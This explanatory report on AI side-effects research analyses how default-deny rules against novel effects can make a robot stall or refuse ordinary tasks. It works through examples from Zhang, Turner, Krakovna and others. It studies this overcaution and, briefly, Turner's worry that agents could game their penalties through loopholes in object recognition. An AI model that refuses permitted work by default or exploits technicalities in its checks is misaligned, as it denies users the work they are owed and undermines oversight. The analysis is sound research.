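# Collapse into inaction when every novel effect is forbidden by default

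## What it means to forbid novel effects by default

A cautious artificial agent can fail by collapsing into inaction. An agent is a program or robot that chooses its own actions to carry out a task. If its designers let it cause only effects that it already knows to be acceptable, it must leave everything else alone. Almost any useful action disturbs something, so the agent may end up standing still, refusing tasks, or endlessly asking for permission. This problem is studied in research on side effects, a branch of AI safety that mostly uses small household examples.

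### The box and the vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the field's usual example. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. The designer gives the robot reward, a numerical score that it tries to maximize, only for moving the box. The robot will probably knock the vase over without malfunctioning. Its objective assigns no value to the vase, so the robot will knock it over to save even a tiny amount of time.

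Subtracting points for a broken vase protects the vase, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a suite of small test environments for such agents, adds scratched furniture and collisions with people. Amodei and colleagues doubt that a designer can identify and penalise every disruption of this sort. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, call it infeasible in practice. They can point to two failures that a careful designer could have missed. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. Another, in South Korea, treated the hair of a woman asleep on the floor as dust and locked into it, a fault discovered only once people in Asia had the machines at home.

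Older, more theoretical problems also give reason to expect gaps. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention the qualification problem (nobody can list all the conditions an action needs in order to go as expected) and the ramification problem (nobody can list all its indirect consequences). Amodei and colleagues see a connection to the frame problem, the difficulty of stating formally what an action leaves unchanged. In conversation, people get around these problems by relying on the listener's common sense. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), Zhang, Durfee and Singh observed that users do the same with machines, because they lack the time, patience or foresight to mention everything relevant and may wrongly assume that a housekeeping robot understands cats and knows what vases are worth.

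### Effects, novel effects and doing nothing

An effect is a change in a feature of the world that results from the agent's actions, such as a box moving or a vase breaking. A side effect is an effect that is not part of the task's goal.

Some researchers define side effects more narrowly. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, said on the podcast AXRP that a side effect is an impact the agent did not need to have in order to reach its objective. Breaking the vase is a side effect because the robot could have walked around it, but breaking eggs to make an omelette is not. Saisubramanian and colleagues use "negative side effects" to mean only the undesired ones. The wider definition suits a rule that works by default, since the rule must apply to an effect before anyone has judged whether the effect is necessary or unwelcome.

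A novel effect is an effect of a kind that never occurred while the agent was learning which effects are acceptable. Whether an effect is novel therefore depends on how broadly the kinds are defined. If they are coarse, few effects are novel, and the agent is allowed to cause some that nobody approved. For example, a robot that has learned it may dirty a doormat might also be allowed to dirty a carpet, because both might count as the same kind of effect. Every scuff counts as novel if the kinds are very fine.

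Zhang and colleagues describe the world as a list of features and sort them by what the agent knows about changing them. The agent knows that it may change free features and must not change locked ones, and it has no information either way about unknown features. In their running example, a robot has to turn off a switch on the far side of a building. The task implies that the robot may change its own location and the position of the switch, so those features are free. Nobody has told the robot whether it may change the carpet, the boxes or the doors, so those are unknown.

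A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each situation. Doing nothing is also a policy, one that leaves the world to run without the agent. In toy environments, programmers supply an action for this, often called the no-op. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the no-op as having the same effect as turning the agent off for one time step. The policy of inaction takes this action at every step. For a physical robot, Amodei and colleagues picture inaction as standing in place and moving none of its motors.

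### Two defaults, and two ways to enforce them

Default-deny forbids every effect that the agent doesn't know to be acceptable, while default-allow forbids only the effects it knows to be unacceptable. The two rules agree about free and locked features, and differ only when the agent doesn't know which kind a feature is.

Subtracting points for a broken vase is a default-allow approach with a short list of prohibitions. Default-deny permits only the effects on an allow list (or whitelist) of those known to be acceptable. Zhang and colleagues adopt default-deny outright: their agent must leave a feature alone "unless changing it is explicitly known to be fine", which in practice means treating unknown features as locked. In the same year, Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, proposed a softer version in *Worrying about the Vase* that penalizes the agent for any change not on its list.

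That difference between forbidding and charging matters for everything that follows. Zhang and colleagues use a hard ban. Their agent solves a constrained problem, which in words comes to this:

> The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected reward among those that never reach a state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value.

No amount of reward buys an exception. A penalty, on the other hand, goes into the same sum as the reward, and the agent maximises

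> reward − λ × penalty

where the penalty measures how much the agent has disturbed and λ, the penalty weight, sets how much a unit of disturbance counts against the task. Krakovna and colleagues prefer this form because bans are too inflexible for a general rule about side effects. Take a ban on making the starting state unreachable. An agent under that ban can never make an omelette, whatever the reward, since it cannot put the eggs back together. With a suitable penalty the agent would still walk around the vase, where it gains only a few seconds by breaking it, and would still break the eggs, where the whole task depends on it.

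An example with invented numbers shows when a penalty and a hard ban lead to different behaviour. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for delivering the box, loses 1 point for taking the detour around the vase, and incurs one unit of penalty, weighted by λ, for breaking the vase. With λ = 3, the straight route scores 10 − 3 = 7, the detour scores 9 and doing nothing scores 0, so the robot takes the detour. If a heavy cupboard blocks the detour, the robot takes the straight route and breaks the vase, because 7 still beats 0. Under a hard ban on breaking the vase, it would do nothing. Raising λ to 12 has the same result, because the straight route then scores −2.

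So a large enough weight turns a penalty into a ban, at least for tasks of bounded value. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) reports a similar result, although its penalty measures changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals, not novelty. The penalty was scaled so that the step onto the goal square, normally worth 1, was worth 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the agent never finished an episode by reaching the goal. A designer who chooses a penalty over a ban can adjust its weight, but still has to find a weight that works.

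### Why choose default-deny

Any list of prohibited or allowed effects will have gaps, and the case for default-deny is that gaps in an allow list do less harm. If a designer forgets to prohibit breaking the vase, the robot breaks it, whereas if the designer leaves something off an allow list, the robot takes a longer route or leaves the box where it was. TurnTrout writes that an incomplete allow list leads to missed opportunities but not unsafe behaviour.

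Missed opportunities are also easier to fix than damage. Turner and colleagues imagine a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its reward was badly specified. The designers can correct the reward within the hour, but the equipment stays broken. If the robot had refused a harmless job instead, they could have added the permission and sent it back to work, losing only an hour. Amodei and colleagues also expect side effects to be negative on average, because a home or an office may already be arranged the way the people in it want, and a disturbance moves it away from that arrangement. If so, forbidding an effect the agent knows nothing about is a better guess than allowing it.

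Computer security researchers had reached the same preference decades earlier. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. One of these, fail-safe defaults, holds that a system should refuse access to a file or program unless some stated condition permits it. They credited the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. They argued partly that the designers of a large system will have thought too little about some files or programs, and that it is safer if the system refuses access to those by default.

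The default also affects which mistakes people find. A faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to wrongly refuse someone, which people soon notice, whereas a faulty mechanism for excluding people tends to wrongly let someone in, which may go unnoticed in normal use. In *Principles*, Levchenko (2017) was still showing students the original page more than forty years later.

The point about detection applies fairly well to robots. Saisubramanian and colleagues report that self-driving cars in Boston, programmed not to hit obstacles, stopped for seagulls that would not leave the road. Those cars had no allow list, but they erred on the side of refusal, and a car stuck behind a seagull is easy to notice. Engineers later added the knowledge that the car may edge forward to startle the birds. The fault in the vacuum cleaner, by contrast, became apparent when the machine caught a sleeping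 woman's hair.

The analogy with security is weaker in other respects. An administrator can go through a computer's files and users and record who needs what, and a refused user can ask for access, but nobody has an inventory of the effects a robot might cause in a house. A gap in the allow list is harmless only if the agent can detect the effect. TurnTrout concedes that his agent would pass powerful magnets over a hard drive without penalty, because the drive still looks like the same object. And a refusal does little harm only where nobody is depending on the agent to act. Still, these weaknesses are tolerable for a robot with a narrow job in a familiar building, and default-deny looks like a good choice there.

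### The argument for collapse

How worthwhile the default is depends on how many opportunities it makes the agent miss. If the agent misses only a few, its owner gives up little for safety. According to the collapse argument, the agent misses practically all of them outside narrow settings.

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, give a small example in which a robot must reach a switch. One route crosses a carpet and dirties it. The others go through a doorway, past boxes the robot has to push aside, and through a second door it has to open. The robot does not know whether it may dirty the carpet, move a box or open the door, so default-deny rules out every route. It can stay where it is, which breaks no rule but earns no reward. Zhang, Durfee and Singh regard this as trivially safe but unsatisfactory, and they add a separate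 requirement that the robot reach its goal.

The general argument extends the robot's predicament to open-ended settings, meaning those in which the designers cannot list beforehand the objects and situations that the agent will meet:

1. The agent may cause only effects that it knows to be acceptable.
2. In open-ended settings, every useful plan has some novel effect.
3. Doing nothing is always permitted.

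Therefore the agent does nothing.

The argument has an unstated step between its first two premises. A novel effect is of a kind the agent never met while learning, so the argument assumes the agent cannot know that the effect is acceptable. An agent allowed to generalize from doormats to carpets would escape the conclusion. If the agent may not generalize this way, premises 1 and 2 rule out every useful plan, and premise 3 guarantees that some policy remains. Other useless policies may also remain, such as pacing on a permitted patch of floor, but they earn no more than standing still.

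The outcome counts as collapse into inaction only if there was an acceptable way to do the task. A robot that stays put has failed if the building's owner would not have minded a dirty carpet, but it was right to stay put if she would have objected to every route. Premise 1 is a decision that designers could make differently. The other two premises are claims about the world, and neither is obvious. A routine errand may involve nothing new, and stopping halfway through lifting a heavy box is not the same as doing nothing.

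## How a ban on novel effects makes doing nothing the best policy

A robot under default-deny might still find something useful that it is allowed to do. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues stated the rule precisely enough to calculate, for small worlds, whether the robot does.

### The ban as a linear program

The model is a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of an agent acting step by step. T(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and r(s, a) is the reward for taking that action. The agent starts in state s₀, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Each state is a list of feature values, such as the robot's location, the position of every door and the cleanliness of the carpet. The agent knows all of this and lacks only some of the user's opinions, so it has to sort the features into free, locked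 and unknown.

In this model, a novel effect is a change to an unknown feature, so the model covers only effects that the agent can foresee. If something is missing from the list of features, the agent can change it without breaking any rule. TurnTrout doubted that anyone could draw up such a list outside a toy world. He asked how an agent would decide whether a door counts as open when it is ajar, or closed but unlocked.

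Zhang and colleagues find the best permitted policy with a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. Each unknown, x(s, a), is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted.

> Maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) over all states and actions, subject to:
>
> Flow: for every state s′, Σ x(s′, a′) = γ Σ x(s, a) T(s′|s, a) + δ(s′, s₀)
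>
> Ban: x(s, a) = 0 for every action in every state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its value in s₀

The term δ(s′, s₀) is 1 for the starting state and 0 for all others. Under the flow constraint, the agent can visit a state only by starting there or by moving there from another state it visits. Without this constraint, the solution could include visits to the switch with no path leading there. The ban treats locked and unknown features alike, which is a form of worst-case planning because the agent plans for a user who objects to everything she has not approved. If the ban covered only locked features, the same program would describe default-allow.

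Suppose only turning off the switch earns a reward, and every route to it changes a locked or unknown feature. The ban sets x to zero in every state with such a change. Under the flow constraint, the agent can enter a state only from one it also visits, so it cannot get past the forbidden states to the switch, and every permitted policy earns exactly 0.

Standing still is one of these policies. With γ = 0.9, its solution has x = 10 for standing still in the starting state and x = 0 everywhere else, which satisfies the flow constraint because 10 = 0.9 × 10 + 1. If moving carries any penalty, such as a small one for using battery charge, standing still is the single best policy.

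The result assumes that only the robot changes anything in the building. If a visitor opened a door that the robot had no permission to open, even a motionless robot would be in a forbidden state.

### How strict the ban is

The ban applies at every moment, so it also rules out temporary changes. A robot that opens a door, goes through and closes it again has still visited a state in which the door was open. Zhang and colleagues consider an extension with "revertible" features, which the robot may change as long as it restores them by the end of the task. Closing the door would then take the robot one extra time step, and the door would no longer be an obstacle. They also mention finer permissions, such as allowing the robot to move a box a short distance. In the basic model, a user who would accept a small nudge but not a long shove can't say so, and if she locks the box, the robot can't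 move it at all.

The ban is even stricter when actions have uncertain results, because the program requires the expected number of visits to a forbidden state to be exactly zero. If a route has a one in a thousand chance of nudging a box, that number is above zero, so the ban excludes the route just as it excludes one that is certain to push the box aside. This problem doesn't arise in the 2018 example, where every action has a certain result. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2020 that designers could put an upper limit on visits to unsafe states instead of requiring none. Without such an allowance, a physical robot might have very few routes left, because wheels slip and arms swing a little wide.

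A robot might also do nothing because it fails to compute a permitted route, even though one exists. Solving the program exactly can be intractable when there are many states, and faster approximate methods may miss the best safe policy.

### The room with the switch

Zhang and colleagues first used the room with the carpet, boxes and doors in 2018. Their version shows that an effect as small as opening a door can block a robot. The robot could take a longer route to avoid the boxes, which might contain something fragile, but it would still have to open the second door.

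Zhang and colleagues say there are also many longer routes they do not draw. If one of these changed nothing, the robot would take it, and the ban would only slow the robot down. Zhang and colleagues ruled out any such route in the 2020 version of the room.

Every route in the example involves either the carpet or the second door, so restrictions on those two are enough to stop the robot. It could set off at once if it were allowed to dirty the carpet, but being allowed to move both boxes would not help. A third box and a third door make no difference, since no sensible route touches them.

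Zhang and colleagues (2020) call a blocking group like the carpet and the door an irreducible infeasible set. If the user locks every feature in the set, the robot has no acceptable way to reach the goal, even if she frees every feature outside the set. If she also frees any one feature in the set, the robot can reach the goal acceptably. Whether a robot stalls therefore depends much more on where the unknown features lie than on how many there are. A robot could work normally among hundreds of ornaments it may not touch if it has a clear corridor, but a single unfamiliar doormat could stop it if the only way out crosses the mat.

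### Telling the user that the robot is stuck

Under the 2018 program, a robot with no permitted route simply stays where it is. Its owner can't tell from looking at it whether it has finished, broken down or decided that the job is forbidden. The requirement that Zhang and colleagues added in 2020, that the robot reach its goal, takes the form of one more constraint:

> Goal: Σ x(s, a) over all goal states and actions ≥ δ_G

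Here δ_G is the minimum presence in goal states the robot must achieve. If the task ends at the goal and the designer does not discount, the sum is the probability that the robot gets there. With discounting, the constraint also acts as a deadline. For example, with γ = 0.9, a single visit to the goal after t steps counts as 0.9^t, so a minimum of 0.5 excludes a robot that takes more than six steps to arrive. A minimum that is too high would therefore exclude a safe but slow route.

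Standing still no longer satisfies the constraints, because it involves no visits to the goal. In the blocked room, the program has no solution, so the robot can report that no policy is *known* to be safe, but not yet that the task is impossible. To find out, it solves the program again with every remaining unknown feature treated as free to change. If there is still no solution, the locked features alone block the task, and the robot stops and tells the user that it cannot reach the goal safely. If there is a solution, the robot may only need the user's permission.

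Collapse into inaction can happen only in this last case, because in any other case the user has already prohibited something on every route. The goal requirement lets the robot tell these situations apart, although it does not get the switch turned off.

### What the robot gives up by standing still

Zhang and colleagues give a smaller numerical example. A robot can reach a switch by an upper path, which changes features 1 and 2, or by a lower path, which changes features 1 and 3. All three features are unknown. The robot estimates that feature 1 is free with probability 0.5, and that features 2 and 3 are each free with probability 0.6.

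Zhang and colleagues use these numbers to compare ways of choosing questions. The comparison of defaults that follows is this report's own arithmetic on their example, and it assumes that the three features are independent.

An acceptable path exists if feature 1 and at least one of the other two features are free, which has probability 0.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.42. A default-deny robot never does the task, because both paths change features it has no information about. A default-allow robot that takes the upper path acts acceptably only if features 1 and 2 are both free, which has probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30.

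| Outcome | Default-deny | Default-allow, upper path |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task acceptably | 0 | 0.30 |
| Changes something the user wanted left alone | 0 | 0.70 |
| Stays put although a path was acceptable | 0.42 | 0 |
| Stays put when no path was acceptable | 0.58 | 0 |

The default-deny robot never moves. In 42% of cases this is a collapse into inaction, because an acceptable path exists. In the other 58%, neither path is acceptable and the robot is right to stay still. The default-allow robot goes wrong in 70% of cases, which are the same 58% plus another 12% where it takes the upper path when only the lower one is acceptable. A robot that could ask about the features would do the task in all of the 42% of cases where an acceptable path exists.

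If the robot can't ask, standing still may well be the better choice. Suppose that doing the task acceptably is worth 1 to the user, and that an unacceptable change leaves her worse off by c overall, even though the switch is now off. Default-allow is then worth 0.30 − 0.70c on average, while standing still is worth 0, so default-allow is better only if c is below about 0.43. The user should therefore prefer the idle robot if an unacceptable outcome would hurt her at least half as much as an acceptable one would help her.

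The ban is harder to defend when the robot is nearly certain that the user won't mind. Suppose that each of the three features is free with probability 0.99. The upper path is then acceptable about 98% of the time, so standing still is the better choice only if an unacceptable change is more than roughly 49 times as bad as success is good. The default-deny robot still does not move, because its program contains no probabilities about what the user wants. It forbids both effects that she would almost certainly accept and effects that she would probably hate.

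### Charging for novel effects instead

A penalty lets the robot weigh a novel effect against the value of the task. If doing nothing earns 0 and incurs no penalty, the agent acts only when

> reward > λ × penalty

Suppose a task is worth 10 points and each novel effect adds one unit of penalty, with λ = 3. A plan with one novel effect scores 7, a plan with two scores 4, and a plan with three scores 1. A plan with four scores −2, so the agent does better by doing nothing, which scores 0, even if none of the four effects would have bothered anyone.

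Lowering λ makes the agent accept more novel effects, but it also reduces the penalty for each harmful one. Suppose that the agent has two jobs, each worth 10 points. The first is in an unfamiliar building and requires four harmless novel effects, so the agent will do it only if λ is below 2.5. The second is in the room with the vase, which is the only thing the agent might disturb. Taking a detour around the vase loses it 3 points, so it will do so only if λ is above 3. No value of λ meets both conditions, so any λ high enough to make the agent spare the vase also makes it refuse to work in the building.

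Doubling the reward to 20 points would help here, because any λ between 3 and 5 would then give the right behaviour in both places. But in a building where the job involves seven harmless novel effects, the agent would work only if λ were below about 2.86, so the problem would return. A penalty that counts novel effects therefore only postpones the collapse. If plans in richer surroundings involve more novel effects while the task's reward stays the same, the agent will eventually stop working.

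### Turner's allow-list agent

In 2018 Alexander Turner built an agent that is penalized for novel effects in this way. Turner writes that the agent learns its allow list from examples of acceptable changes. It divides the world into objects and assigns each one probabilities of being a vase, a chair, a heap of shards and so on. If its action shifts probability from one class to another, it receives a penalty proportional to the amount shifted, unless the list allows that change. For example, if the agent is 95% confident that an object is a vase, bumps into it, and is then only 5% confident, the penalty is proportional to 0.90. The list is directional, so allowing shards to become a vase does not allow a vase to become shards.

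TurnTrout also sketches a graded version. The agent would represent objects as points in a learned space, with similar objects close together, and the penalty for a change would depend on its distance from the nearest change on the list. An effect that closely resembled an approved one would incur only a small penalty. In the example with λ = 3, the agent could cause far more than three such effects before it stopped. This would help only if the unfamiliar effects resemble familiar ones and the learned space puts harmful changes far from harmless ones.

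He tested the version with object classes in 100 randomly generated grid worlds. The reward was for reaching a goal square as quickly as possible, with no explicit penalty for breaking things. An ordinary agent trained by Q-learning, which learns the value of each action by trial and error, broke over 80 vases. With a reasonable amount of noise in its object recognition, the agent with the allow list completed every level without side effects.

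The agent was penalized for every effect not on its list, and it still completed all 100 grids without side effects. This doesn't refute the collapse argument, because every grid must have had a route that caused no side effects. The test shows that the agent will find and take a harmless detour when there is one, but it doesn't show what the agent would do in a grid where every route breaks something.

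The 2018 experiments by Zhang and colleagues have the same limitation. In each of 1,500 trials, they placed ten carpets at random in a six-by-six grid, with the robot in one corner and the switch in the opposite one. They deliberately kept the left column and the top row free of carpets so that the robot always had a safe path, because the method they were testing improves on a safe policy that the robot already has. Following those two edges takes ten moves, while the diagonal takes five. Neither experiment could have produced a collapse. They do support a more modest point in favour of default-deny, that a robot with a harmless way around loses time but can still finish the task. Even then, Zhang and colleagues warn that the robot's inefficiency may surprise the user.

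When a reader asked how his approach compared with theirs, TurnTrout replied that his agent can trade an unknown effect against a large reward, and can act even when no perfect outcome is available. This is an advantage over a hard ban. In the room with the switch, the agent would cross the carpet if the reward were large enough. But the advantage lasts only while the reward exceeds the total penalty.

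An early critic of allow lists objected more broadly that people often do not know exactly which actions they want from an agent in a complex task, so an allow list could keep it from being useful or from finding solutions nobody had foreseen. The critic thought the agent could partly avoid this by asking about effects not on the list, or by accepting a penalty when the reward was high enough. Turner considered the problem fairly benign as long as the agent could ask. He was more worried that an intelligent agent would find ways to pursue its goal to extremes without being penalised, either by making changes the list allowed or by exploiting technicalities in how it recognised objects.

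The critic's point about unforeseen solutions applies even to an agent that keeps working. A list learned from demonstrations contains the effects of methods that people already use. If the agent finds a better method, it is penalized for any new effects and may go back to the old method. Its owner would then see the robot get the job done and have no particular reason to suspect that it had found a better method.

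## How often a useful plan has a novel effect

The second premise of the collapse argument is that every useful plan in an open-ended setting has some novel effect. Whether this is true can depend on how broadly the designers define the kinds of effect, because that definition determines which effects count as novel.

### What counts as new

Suppose a robot learned its job by moving boxes around a house. If its designers describe effects by the positions of particles, every push is new, because no arrangement of particles ever repeats exactly. Default-deny would stop the robot from pushing a box it pushed yesterday. If the designers record only that "an object moved", the robot has caused that kind of effect thousands of times, and default-deny would let it sweep a vase off a table.

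The object classes that TurnTrout used lie between these extremes. Smashing a vase counts as an effect, but carrying it to another shelf doesn't. With 100 classes there are 100 × 99 = 9,900 possible changes from one class to another, and the agent's examples are unlikely to cover them all. The allow list is closed under transitivity, so if the examples show eggs becoming batter and batter becoming cake, the agent is also allowed to turn eggs into cake.

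His proposed learned space measures novelty by distance, so an effect can be slightly new. Chipping the rim of a vase, for example, would count as a small movement in this space, even though the object is still classed as a vase. A designer who wants a yes-or-no answer has to choose a cut-off distance. The share of changes that count as new falls from practically all at a cut-off of zero to none at a large enough cut-off.

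For a robot that has only ever moved boxes, the four descriptions would sort three effects roughly like this:

| Effect | Particle positions | "An object moved" | Object classes | Learned space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing an unfamiliar box | New | Familiar | No effect | Little or no distance |
| Chipping a vase | New | Familiar | No effect | Small distance |
| Smashing a vase | New | Familiar | New | Large distance |

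The last column assumes that the space puts similar objects close together. TurnTrout thought this assumption was reasonable but needed further study. He also worried that an agent might change how it represents objects while it is in use. For example, an agent's allow list might not permit breaking up a tile floor. If the agent later represents the floor as separate tiles, it may no longer register removing one as a side effect, even though neither the floor nor the list has changed.

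Premise 2 is therefore trivially true if effects are described particle by particle, and nearly always false if they are described only as "an object moved". The descriptions worth testing are between these two levels of detail, where a small share of effects is new.

### How small chances add up

Suppose each effect of a plan is new with probability p, independently of the others. A plan with k effects is then free of novelty with probability

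> (1 − p)^k

If each effect independently has a 1% chance of being novel, a plan with 10 effects has a 90% chance of containing no novel effects. That chance falls to 37% with 100 effects and 5% with 300. Describing the effects in more detail lowers it further, because there are more effects to count and each is more likely to be new. For example, a robot that "moved a box" may also have scuffed the floor, stirred up dust and uncovered a pale patch of carpet.

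Independence is a strong assumption, because novel effects probably come in clusters. An unfamiliar building, for example, makes many things new at once. Suppose nine errands in ten take place in familiar buildings where nothing is new, and the tenth in an unfamiliar building where 10% of effects are new. The average is still 1%, but about 90% of errands with 100 effects now have no novel effects, compared with 37% under independence. In the unfamiliar building, however, such an errand is almost certain to have a novel effect, and premise 2 is about places like that.

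### Estimating the share of new effects

The 1% above is invented, but a designer could estimate the real figure from a record of the effects the robot has seen. Statisticians call the quantity the missing mass, which *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines as the total probability of everything absent from a sample. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked out a way to estimate it while breaking German ciphers during the Second World War. The Good–Turing estimate is

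> number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of observations

Kinds of effect seen exactly once are called singletons. If a robot had seen every observation in the record but one, the remaining one would be new to it exactly when its kind was a singleton. With 300 singletons among 10,000 observations, 3% of the observations would have been new in this way, so we estimate that 3% of the robot's next effects will be new. If an action has 50 independent effects, the probability that at least one is novel is 1 − 0.97^50, or 78%.

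With this many observations, the estimate is fairly precise. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case average squared error between 0.608/n and 0.618/n for n observations. For n = 10,000, that corresponds to a typical error of at most about 0.8 percentage points. If the true share were 2.2% instead of 3%, the 50-effect action would have a novel effect 67% of the time, and if it were 3.8%, 86% of the time.

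Small records are much less reliable. In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) asked a language model the same question 15 times and sorted the answers into six meanings, three of which appeared only once. The estimated probability that the next answer has a new meaning is therefore 3/15, or 20%, close to the 21% they assumed as the true value. But one more meaning that appeared only once would have raised the estimate to nearly 27%. A record of a few dozen effects therefore gives a robot's owner little idea of how often the robot will stall.

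A more serious difficulty in open-ended settings is that the Good–Turing estimate assumes future effects come from the same source as past ones. If the robot trained in one house and then works in another, the estimate will probably be too low, because the second house contains things that could not have appeared in the record.

### Why more training may not help much

More observations reduce the share of new effects, but the speed depends on how many rare kinds there are. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analysed a simple learner that memorises what it has seen and makes an error whenever something new appears. A default-deny agent that can't generalize is in the same position, except that it refuses instead of making an error. If kind i occurs with probability θᵢ, the chance that the next observation is of a kind absent from the first n is

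> Σ θᵢ (1 − θᵢ)^n

Each term is the probability that kind i has not appeared so far, multiplied by the probability that it appears next.

If there are m equally likely kinds of effect, the sum is about e^(−n/m), which falls quickly as n grows. A robot that still finds 3% of effects new after 10,000 observations would find about 0.09% new after 20,000. An action with 50 independent effects would then have a novel one about 4% of the time, so the collapse into inaction would be mostly over.

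Many real data sets instead have a long tail, with a few very common kinds and many rare ones. Word frequencies in text are the usual example. In a Zipf distribution, the frequency of the i-th most common kind is proportional to i^−(α+1) for some positive α. Hutter shows that the share of new observations then falls roughly as n^(−α/(1+α)). With α = 1, it falls as one over the square root of n, so the robot needs four times as many observations to halve it. After 40,000 observations, 1.5% of effects would still be new, and the 50-effect action would still have a novel effect 53% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take roughly 8.6 million observations. The share falls much more slowly when α is smaller, and with α = 0.1, halving it takes about 2,000 times as much data.

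It is a reasonable guess that the effects of household work follow such a distribution. A robot opens doors and moves chairs every day, but it might only once make a neighbour's dog bark or disturb a stack of sheet music. A long tail at least makes the Good–Turing estimate more trustworthy. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) cites a result by Ohannessian and Dahleh that the estimate's relative error disappears as data accumulate if the tail falls off roughly as a power law, but is not guaranteed to disappear in general.

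### New points and new kinds

A result from geometry seems at first to prove premise 2. If a designer describes each effect by a list of measurements, each effect is a point in a space with one dimension per measurement. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains them and the straight line segment between any two points in the region. For pins on a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

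Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with more than about 100 dimensions, a new point almost never lies inside the convex hull of the training data. They draw on a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points spread uniformly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull unless the number of earlier points exceeds 2^(d/2)/d. For d = 100, that is about 11 trillion points, but the figure is only a rough guide because the theorem describes the limit as d grows.

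They found the same pattern in photographs. A trained neural network turned each image into 512 numbers, and they checked how many new images fell inside the hull of a million training images when they used only some of those numbers. With 10 randomly chosen numbers, 90% of the new images fell inside, compared with 26% for 20 numbers and 1% for 30.

An agent that treated every point outside the hull as a novel effect would almost always be stuck, and would refuse actions it could handle perfectly well. Balestriero and colleagues point out that networks perform very well on images outside the hull, and conclude that whether a point lies inside it is a poor guide to how well a model will do. A box slightly heavier than any the robot has moved before lies outside the hull of the earlier boxes, but nobody would call moving it a new kind of effect. New effects can also lie inside the hull. If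 a robot has parked a trolley on either side of a doorway, parking it in the doorway is a point between two familiar ones, but it has the new effect of blocking the way out.

A point's distance from familiar ones is more informative. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that new images fall outside the convex hull of the training set, but much closer to it than images with randomly shuffled pixels. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) answered Balestriero and colleagues by compressing the network's internal representation of each image. The networks he tested represented an image with 128 numbers, which he could reduce to eight, or even four, with almost no loss of accuracy. Nearly all new images lay inside the hull in the compressed space.

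He also tried a 16-number version, in which about half the new images lay inside the hull. Distance to the nearest training image predicted whether the network would classify an image correctly, but being inside the hull did not reliably do so. This supports measuring novelty by distance, as TurnTrout proposed. It also partly supports default-deny. Accuracy fell as images got further from the training data, so an agent that generalizes from doormats to carpets has less reason to trust its judgement about something that resembles neither.

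### Many plans, and the effects they share

The calculations so far cover a single plan, but premise 2 is that every plan has a novel effect, and the robot needs only one that doesn't. Suppose a task has twenty possible plans, each with 300 effects and so about a 5% chance of having no novel ones. If the plans are independent, the chance that at least one has no novel effects is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. With a hundred plans, it is over 99%. So even when nearly every plan has a novel effect, the robot can usually work, as long as it can find one that doesn't.

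This is the best objection to premise 2, but it assumes the plans are independent, which is its weak point. Every plan for bringing a parcel in from the porch involves opening the front door, lifting the parcel and putting it down somewhere. Suppose all twenty plans share 200 of their 300 effects. The robot is familiar with all 200 only 13% of the time (0.99^200), and in the other 87% of cases every plan is blocked. Adding more plans that share these effects can't raise the chance of finding one with no novel effects above 13%.

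The doorway and the carpet in the room with the switch block the robot in the same way. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) mention a simpler case in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*. A robot has to push a box across a floor entirely covered by a rug, so every route dirties the rug, even if there are thousands of routes.

Long plans are a problem even if they share no effects. When p = 1%, a plan with 1,000 independent effects is clean only about 0.004% of the time, so the robot would need around 16,000 independent plans for an even chance of finding a clean one. It would also have to predict every effect of each plan accurately enough to recognise the clean one.

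Premise 2 is therefore too strong for tasks that offer many separate routes, such as crossing a room, and Turner's agent found harmless detours in its grids. The premise is much more plausible when the goal itself involves something new. Every plan for installing an unfamiliar appliance has the effect of installing it, so the agent can't avoid that novel effect by choosing a different plan.

### What coarse descriptions hide

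A designer could avoid most of these blockages by using broader kinds, at the risk of permitting harmful effects along with harmless ones. Stuart_Armstrong (2019), in *Reversible changes*, illustrates this with a robot whose quickest route runs through a shallow pool. On the way, the robot would kick a bucket of water from the edge into the pool, and the bucket's water has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's.

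If people care only about having roughly a bucketful of water, the robot can undo the spill by refilling the bucket from the pool. If they care about the salts in the water, restoring it is difficult and takes a lot of work, and if they care about the exact molecules, restoring it is impossible. The bucket might hold plain water, water carefully balanced for an industrial process, or water from the last bath someone's husband took before he died.

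Suppose the robot has learned that it may spill plain water. If it describes the effect as "water tipped into the pool", default-deny won't stop it from spilling the industrial water, because that effect is already familiar. Adding the exact salt balance to the description makes spilling the industrial water a new effect, but it does the same for almost every other bucket, so the robot stops even for water that nobody wants. Even a complete chemical analysis wouldn't show that the bathwater is precious.

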